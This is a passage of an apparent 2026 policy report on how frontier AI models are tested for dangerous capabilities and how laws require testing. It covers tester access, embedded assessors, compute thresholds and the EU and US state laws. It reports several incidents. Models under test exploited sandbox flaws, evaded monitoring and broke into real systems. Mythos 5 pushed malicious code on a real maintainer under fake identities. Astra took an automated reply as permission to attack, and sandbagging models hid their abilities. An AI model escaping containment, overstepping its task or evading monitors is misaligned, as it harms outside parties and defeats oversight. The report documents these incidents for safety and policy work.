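| AL2, "grey box" | Also fine-tune the model and see some internal values, such as the probability of each output token | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error for the company's own tests | Large jumps in capability |
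| AL3, "white box" | Also read and change the model's internal activity, and fine-tune it towards any objective | Full internal test reports and transcripts | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

If a model completes an attack, a tester with AL1 access has shown that it can. Failure is much harder to interpret at this level, because nobody can try every possible prompt and the result depends heavily on the tester's skill. Rare behaviour is particularly hard to rule out. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only sample outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With access to the token probabilities, the tester can often calculate the chance of a given short answer directly.

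Fine-tuning makes a bigger difference. Taylor and colleagues restored the hidden abilities of sandbagging models by training them on a single correct example, which a tester with AL1 access couldn't do. AL2 access therefore gives much better support to a claim that a model lacks an ability, which is what a developer has to claim to stay below a capability threshold. At AL3, testers can also alter the model's internal activity to check whether it behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Even then, they can't rule out that someone will find a better way to elicit the ability.

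Testers also need enough time to use their access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In three weeks or less, testers can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Over a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version outsiders test may differ from the one the public gets.

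Developers also have legitimate reasons to limit access. Someone with access to token probabilities can work out details of a model's design, and stolen fine-tuning results could help criminals get past its safeguards. RUSI, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts to produce a matrix of the risks of each type of access (RUSI, 2026). Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks, for example by keeping the model on their own servers and letting testers work through a restricted interface.

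### What testers have received

AISI's hacking tests are at the high-access end of AL1. The institute often gets models before release and with their hacking filters off, so it can measure much more than an ordinary customer could. But it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it has no legal power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that its way of working has come under threat.

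In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a newspaper report explaining that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with AISI before release, and had since reversed the request. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off, which requires OpenAI's cooperation. A request from a foreign government was apparently enough to put AISI's hacking tests, the longest public series of them, at risk.

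CAISI also tests models under voluntary agreements. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear what standards the agency would use. Without a published standard, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a favourable result meant that a model was safe or that the test was easy.

METR has also tested models before release, and it sometimes gets information it can't check. In one case, OpenAI assured it that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. METR had to take OpenAI's word for this, which is better than nothing because a false assurance would be embarrassing if it came out.

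### Assessors inside the company

Testing a model through an interface can't show how its developer uses and supervises it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent assessors inside the company, with roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do the same kind of work. Regulators already do something like this in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

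METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The assessment found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was a setting that could cause the company's systems to misclassify an agent's traffic, making the traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice this weakness.

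The second assessment was more limited. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Although they worked on site, they had less access in one respect than AL1 provides, since AL1 at least lets testers query the model.

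Access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much, either. After METR's longer stay at Anthropic in the autumn, the company redacted most of the key evidence. A Brookings article makes the general point in its title, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely look bad. The assessors would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government if nobody at the company dealt with them.

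The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded assessors. An assessor may overhear trade secrets, although companies can supervise visitors and bar them from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. The legal risk is harder to remove. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could order an AI company to hand over an assessor's notes. As long as assessments are voluntary, a more secretive competitor can avoid this risk by not hosting assessors.

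One suggested remedy is an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would make the assessments much less valuable, because the public would be least likely to see the worst findings. Qualified assessors are also scarce. If METR sends staff to work inside companies, it has fewer people to test new models before release.

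### Tests that reached real systems

Outside access can also create danger, as testers discovered in the summer of 2026. Models being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI acted against real people or organisations, and containment failed in different ways.

OpenAI's models exploited a flaw in their isolated environment and evded the company's monitoring before breaking into Hugging Face. At Anthropic, misconfigured test environments gave models internet access, and they got into the live systems of three organisations, which nobody noticed at first. A similar mistake reportedly let a Meta model compromise another company's systems. AISI, by contrast, had deliberately turned internet access on.

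AISI compared two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files directly to people, and one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

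Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine affected runs must have been Mythos 5's. AISI tested Mythos 5 in 43 runs, so about one in five was affected, compared with one in 35 for Sol. But these rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

The behaviour started on July 25, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI's security staff discovered it on July 28, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases there was no technical barrier to stop the agent, so the outcome depended on someone being alert.

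Flaws in the test were partly responsible. Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. Neither problem fully explains what happened, because Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

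It is also unclear whether the models understood that the targets were real. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems the company found to controls on internet access, and mainly describes models that believed they were in a simulation. AISI's evidence on this question was mixed. The answer matters for judging a model's propensities, but it doesn't change the risk to a maintainer who receives the malicious code.

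### Realism against containment

Testers gave models internet access because real attackers download tools and look things up, so an offline test may understate what a model could do for them. Irregular warns that without the internet "threat scenarios lose fidelity". But models that are better at hacking can do more damage during a realistic test, and they are also the ones that most need realistic testing. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

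The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly, requiring staff to justify it each time, and would monitor tests as they ran so that it could block actions outside the task. It would also design tests on the assumption that a model may exceed its instructions, and add extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had made these changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its testing. AISI also planned an independent review of the incident by METR.

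Developers were stricter about internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training its most advanced models. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

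Anthropic's suspension protects outsiders better than AISI's case-by-case approach, but it probably makes tests less realistic too. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, and finer controls could allow that while preventing them from contacting outsiders. Either change also makes it harder to compare model generations, because a model that can no longer download tools may score lower than its predecessor for that reason alone.

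### Astra in a simulated world

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its release without putting outsiders at risk. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the test, which used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the outside world. When Astra issued a command or sent a message, another model generated the response, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI switched off Astra's hacking filters and asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

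In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on a software project outside its task in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a smaller set. Astra typically wrote malicious code and created fake identities to submit it to the project, much as Mythos 5 had done on the real internet. In some runs, Astra argued against reviewers who had correctly identified the danger.

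Simulation also let AISI test possible causes, which it could not responsibly do with real targets. In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, it told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour, but a model that still sometimes attacks outsiders after a clear warning is not safe to leave unsupervised.

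The set-up may have made Astra look worse than it would in ordinary use. Astra often requested permission before attacking, but received only an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have refused. Astra may also have detected the simulation and behaved differently because nothing was at stake. AISI considers this possibility the main limitation, and had already seen an agent infer from its surroundings that it was in one of the institute's tests.

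A simulation is also a poor test of capability. If another model decides how the simulated project responds, a completed attack shows what Astra would attempt, but not whether its code would have worked or a real maintainer would have believed it. Cyber ranges test capability better because the software in them actually runs. AISI's simulation is more useful as a test of propensity, and Mythos 5's similar behaviour against real people makes the result harder to dismiss as a product of the simulation.

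OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about the trend, finding Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both organisations could be right, because they tested different situations. In OpenAI's honeypot tests, Astra could attack the test's own infrastructure but never did. In AISI's scenarios, the available targets were outside software projects. Astra may have improved in one situation and become worse in the other. Someone who read only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to be the safer model in AISI's scenarios too. If each organisation ran the other's scenarios on both models, they could find out how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of situation and how much from how each runs its tests.

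## The argument from capability measurements to regulation

To argue from a high score on a dangerous capability test that a government should regulate AI models, one also needs claims about harm, timing, how companies behave and what the regulation would achieve. The full argument has five premises, but people who use it often defend only one or two.

| Premise | What test results can contribute |
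|---|---|
| 1. The tests measure a real ability. | Most of the evidence |
| 2. That ability adds to the harm that existing tools allow. | Part of the evidence, if testers compare the model with existing tools |
| 3. It is growing fast enough that waiting is costly. | The speed of growth, but not the cost of waiting |
| 4. Voluntary measures will not suffice. | Very little, apart from tests of companies' safeguards |
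| 5. The proposed rule reduces the harm at acceptable cost. | Almost nothing |

If the five premises are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. But a law that requires developers to publish their test results can be justified by much weaker versions of these premises than a law that blocks a release.

### What a result should change

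The best evidence that tests measure a real ability comes from hacking, where OpenAI, AISI and Irregular all saw GPT-6 Astra exploit working software. The main objection is that contamination, cheating and simplified targets can inflate scores. Testers can reply that they look for these errors, and that weak elicitation lowers scores. They can rarely eliminate either kind of error, so it matters how much an imperfect result should change anyone's mind.

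Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(ability | result) = P(result | ability) × P(ability) / P(result).

Suppose experts think, before testing, that a model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous ability. A test detects the ability 70% of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the ability, and the test detects it in 140 and misses it in 60. Of the 800 without it, the test wrongly flags 40 and clears 760.

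- After a positive result, the chance that the model has the ability is 140 / (140 + 40), or about 78%.
- After a negative result, it is 60 / (60 + 760), or about 7%.

The positive result multiplies the odds by 14 (0.70 / 0.05), while the negative result divides them by only about 3 (0.95 / 0.30). A positive result is therefore stronger evidence that the model has the capability than a negative result is that it lacks it. A second negative result would lower the chance that the model has the capability to about 2%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests use the same weak scaffold, the second adds much less evidence.

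The asymmetry comes from the error rates I have assumed, and it can reverse.

A quiz on basic virology might flag 95% of models that could help build a weapon, but also 30% of those that couldn't. If the chance that a model could help is again 20% before the test, a negative result lowers it to about 2%, while a positive result raises it to only 44%. This is why developers could once rule out biological dangers with simple question sets, and why high scores on the same sets are now only weak evidence of danger. A test of whether a model can complete an attack on a realistic network is closer to the first example, because a model is unlikely to succeed by accident but may fail because it has too few tokens or needs a better scaffold.

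Whether a remaining 7% is acceptable depends on the stakes, which the test doesn't measure. A safeguard that would fully prevent the harm is worth having at 7% if the harm is more than about 14 times as costly as the safeguard.

### Safety outside the model

The best-known objection to the second premise comes from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether a model is safe depends mostly on where and how people use it. For example, a phishing email can be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to a malicious web page. The model never sees that page, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about biology in general.

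They conclude that most defences belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also want analysts to assess marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse. Working with a larger group, they found that openly released models added little risk from automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk from fake intimate images.

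A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of these points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the product around it or in the setting where people use it, and that the choice should be made case by case.

The case for protections in the model has become stronger since 2024, at least for hacking. A model that only drafts an email leaves the rest of the attack to a person, whereas the Astra models carried out every step of the attack on Zero Energy. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves said testers should watch for models automating a whole attack, so that defenders would get early warning. But their point about context still applies, because a criminal and a security tester can give a model the same instructions, and a ban on hacking help would stop both. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026),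 a reader quotes Bruce Schneier as saying that the 271 Firefox flaws Mozilla fixed "will never again be available to attackers".

Capability scores can therefore support the second premise only when combined with a comparison to existing tools and with evidence from uplift trials and real attacks. That evidence is now fairly good for hacking but much weaker for biology.

### The evidence dilemma

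The *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures they take early may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took up the dilemma in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. They recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, but they don't think policymakers need to see the harm first, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They also count simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, and they recommend using policy to generate more.

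The harm from waiting to regulate depends on how fast capabilities grow compared with how fast governments act. If a law takes two years to pass and come into force, hacking time horizons would grow 8-fold or about 34-fold in that time, at the two growth rates AISI has estimated. A law written around the models available at the start could be badly out of date by the time it applied.

#### Forecasts as evidence

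Past forecasts give some idea of whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

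Todd's forecasts were among the more aggressive, but several were still far too low. He expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

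Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, the hacking benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The most alarmed forecasters overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

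So officials who assumed slow progress would have been wrong more often than those who assumed fast progress, and forecasts about hacking were less accurate even in a year when forecasters did well overall. But most of these forecasting questions were about benchmarks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest.

Forecasts about the economy support the sceptics more. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A model can pass a test years before it changes a profession, and opponents of AI alarm also point to failed predictions about jobs. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has admitted that his predictions about radiologists were wrong.

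This is a good reason to doubt that harm will grow as fast as scores. But changing a profession requires thousands of hospitals to adopt the technology, while a serious cyberattack requires only one capable group. The NCSC expects models with abilities like Astra's to be openly available in 2027, and few laws could pass and take effect before then.

The absence of major accidents so far is also weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

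### If-then commitments

One way to handle the dilemma is to agree on a response before the evidence arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if those protections aren't ready.

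Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise someone on building a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model would cross the threshold if its advice gave that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer could then release the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and would have to store it where terrorists were highly unlikely to be able to steal it. Because tests are imperfect, the protections should start when a model comes near the threshold.

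This approach can appeal to people who disagree about when the danger will arrive, because it requires protections soon if the danger comes soon and little more than testing if it never comes. Karnofsky thought companies should try such commitments voluntarily, but that regulators would eventually have to enforce them because companies wouldn't forgo large commercial opportunities indefinitely.

Anthropic's experience supports him on that point. Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 and led the February 2026 revision that replaced most of its firm commitments to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because crossing the next threshold would have forced a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by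 the governance research group GovAI, reports that Anthropic gave this perverse incentive as one reason for the revision.

Some people had taken the old commitments more literally than Karnofsky did. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees explicitly describing the policy as a commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

Karnofsky also concluded that he had expected too much of the tests. He had imagined that a model would visibly cross a single threshold. Instead, Anthropic entered what he calls a "grey zone", where it could not show that the biological risk was low. After more than nine months of further work and a large randomised trial, it could not show that the risk was high either. He thought that a company that paused in this zone would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

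Voluntary measures have already achieved a good deal, which is the best argument that they might be enough. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to jailbreak for weapons-related purposes, and OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training runs in 2026. But each company chose the length of its own delay, and neither could bind its competitors. This is why Karnofsky now thinks that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

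A law would not remove every problem Karnofsky identifies. If crossing a legal threshold is burdensome, developers will still have a reason to conclude that their models haven't crossed it, so the law would need testers who don't work for them. The law would also have little effect on foreign developers, and Karnofsky warns that patchy enforcement could put responsible companies at a disadvantage.

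The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people writing commitments in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI showed signs of deception, that models have since shown such signs, and that companies should therefore pause now. This is a fair warning against moving thresholds whenever a model reaches them. But people in 2020 might have expected such behaviour to come with serious harm, and it is reasonable to revise a threshold after learning that the behaviour doesn't.

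### Rules that produce evidence

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the rule. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. They think the opposite about process rules, because such rules produce the missing evidence.

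They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They also explain that companies may not create the necessary records voluntarily, because lawyers commonly advise them not to write down a product's dangers. Such documents could help an opponent in court.

Casper and colleagues answer the possible objection that these duties are too burdensome by pointing out that the largest developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. Another possible objection is that the duties will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

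The second reply is convincing. The first works better for OpenAI than for a small company, and even large developers would have to compete for a limited number of qualified assessors. Information is also less useful if nobody can check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the US government's classified cyber assessments for this reason, since the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

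The two sides of this debate agree more than the public argument suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also favour policies that generate evidence. According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and to build resilience against catastrophes. They disagree with many advocates of regulation about drastic restrictions, which they think would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The essay argues that AI may change human life more than any earlier technology, in which case ordinary caution could be far too little. Capability tests can't settle that disagreement, because they can help decide which models a restriction should cover but not whether its benefits outweigh the burden on researchers, defenders and customers.

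### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think the argument serves the companies that supply the test results. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it. A column in The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. If only a few rich companies can afford to comply with AI rules, alarming scores could help them keep rivals out.

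Several articles discuss this charge. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose its share of an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that the company gave $40M to a political group and that some lawmakers see a disguised attempt to shut out competitors. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

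In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls the charge clearly false. He argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that many independent experts share their concern. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Researchers in the same survey expected AI to solve a great mathematical problem around 2054, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen. But it shows that the worry didn't originate in corporate marketing.

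The companies' political behaviour doesn't fit a simple plot either. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. A company that wanted the highest possible barrier would have done the reverse, although one that wanted rules it could easily comply with might have done this. The large developers also don't act together. A group with links to OpenAI campaigned against a New York candidate whom Anthropic-affiliated groups had supported with about $10 million.

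A company's motives also don't make its test results false, and outsiders confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview was a real advance in hacking. Regulatory capture is a much more serious objection to the fifth premise than to the first, because a company can report its scores honestly and still lobby for rules that suit it. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of capture by having independent bodies do the testing and applying costly duties only to developers of the most capable models.

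### Low scores as a case against regulation

Industries also have a history of using uncertainty to avoid regulation. Casper and colleagues compare recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and fossil fuels, including a doctor's 1965 testimony that the US Congress should not act without "reasonably positive evidence". They also criticise a prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy because it did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had company ties. A call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but this history doesn't show that any particular call is one. The objection about motives is also no stronger here than it is against Anthropic.

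The fight over SB 1047 is the clearest example of people arguing against new regulation because the evidence for it is weak. Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and Newsom wrote in his veto that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued a few months later that governments should keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risks.

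They were largely right about the models of the time. RAND had found no significant help from models in planning a biological attack, and even Karnofsky thought the best models weren't close to his threshold. But in June 2025, nine months after the veto, Bommasani and colleagues reported that evidence of weapons-related risks had grown since their draft in March. OpenAI expected its models to cross its High threshold for biology soon, Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyberattacks.

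A low score is a good reason not to restrict the tested model if the testers made a serious effort to bring out its abilities. It is much weaker evidence about the next model, and a law usually has to cover several generations of models. People who dismiss high scores because the tests are unrealistic have the same reason to be cautious about low scores from those tests.

Under an if-then rule, a model that scored well below the threshold would be exempt from the costly requirements, so developers of weaker models would have a reason to want good tests. A low score is an argument against restricting a model, but not against requiring its developer to test it.

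## Laws that require testing and reporting

Most existing laws on frontier models require developers to test them and report the results, but set no score that would block a release. The European Union and three US states have such laws. They differ on which models they cover, who does the testing, what the developer must disclose, and what anyone must do about a bad result.

### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

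President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the US government. The order defined these models by what they could do, such as making it much easier for a non-expert to design a biological weapon. There was no agreed test for these abilities, so the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) until the Commerce Department set technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

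Developers had to report their training plans, security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which people look for harmful behaviour. The order didn't specify a result that would stop a release. No publicly known model had used 10^26 operations at the time. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. His administration argued that the requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and would stifle innovation.

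California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to check whether a model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, hire an outside auditor every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that there was little evidence that the models of the time were dangerous. Supporters got some new evidence on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for chemical and biological risk, higher than any of its earlier models. Yoshua Bengio said the rating made such a law more urgent. But OpenAI had found only that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and it considered the risk limited because those experts already knew so much. The finding was a good reason to test the next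 model carefully but a weak reason to restrict o1.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill 17 days later. He asked for empirical evidence and objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### Why laws count computing power

Before training starts, a developer can calculate how much computing a model will need but can't yet test its abilities. A computing threshold therefore lets legal duties begin early. It is also harder to manipulate than a test score, because a developer can get a low score by making little effort to elicit the model's abilities, but that doesn't change how much computing was used to train it.

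A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below the American one of 10^26.

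More computing generally produces a more capable model, but the relation is loose. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is well below both thresholds and less than a tenth as many as Llama 3.1 took, yet the model did better than Llama 3.1 on many benchmarks.

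Fixed thresholds go out of date too. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. Meanwhile, as developers spend more on training, the same threshold will cover more and more models far behind the frontier.

Training also accounts for only part of what a model can do. AISI made the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks about seven times as long just by raising the token budget.

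California and New York add a revenue test, which spares small companies most of the costs. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train a leading model and avoid most of the duties. Executive Order 14409 instead uses measured ability, but it covers only hacking, and its threshold is classified.

Computing power works best as a first filter for deciding which developers should have to test their models. The test results can then determine what safeguards each model needs. Current laws identify these developers fairly well, but mostly let the companies decide which safeguards the results call for.

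### The laws in Europe and three US states

The table compares the EU's AI Act with the two best-known state laws. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the others already apply.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^25 operations, with exceptions in both directions | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California |
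| Testing | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; the European Commission can also test | Developer, which must disclose the role of any outside evaluators | Developer, with a new state office to assess developers |
| Disclosure | Detailed reports to the Commission, summaries for the public | Safety framework and release reports for the public, incidents to the state | Safety framework for the public, incidents to the state within 72 hours |
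| Bad result | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level before proceeding | Follow the company's own framework | Follow the company's own framework |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group, but the developer can present evidence that it doesn't. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold, partly on the basis of benchmark results and the number of users.

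Since August 2, 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale by then. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses such as hiring.

A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out the details of the EU AI Act's requirements, and companies can follow it to show that they comply. It covers weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the Code defines levels of risk in advance, decides which are acceptable, and proceeds with a model only if its risks are acceptable. The developer must normally bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. It has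 two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty, but Meta must still obey the Act.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model and test it, ask the developer to restrict or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion. The Commission is the only one of these regulators that can both check a developer's results independently and impose a fine large enough to matter to the biggest companies.

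#### California, New York and Illinois

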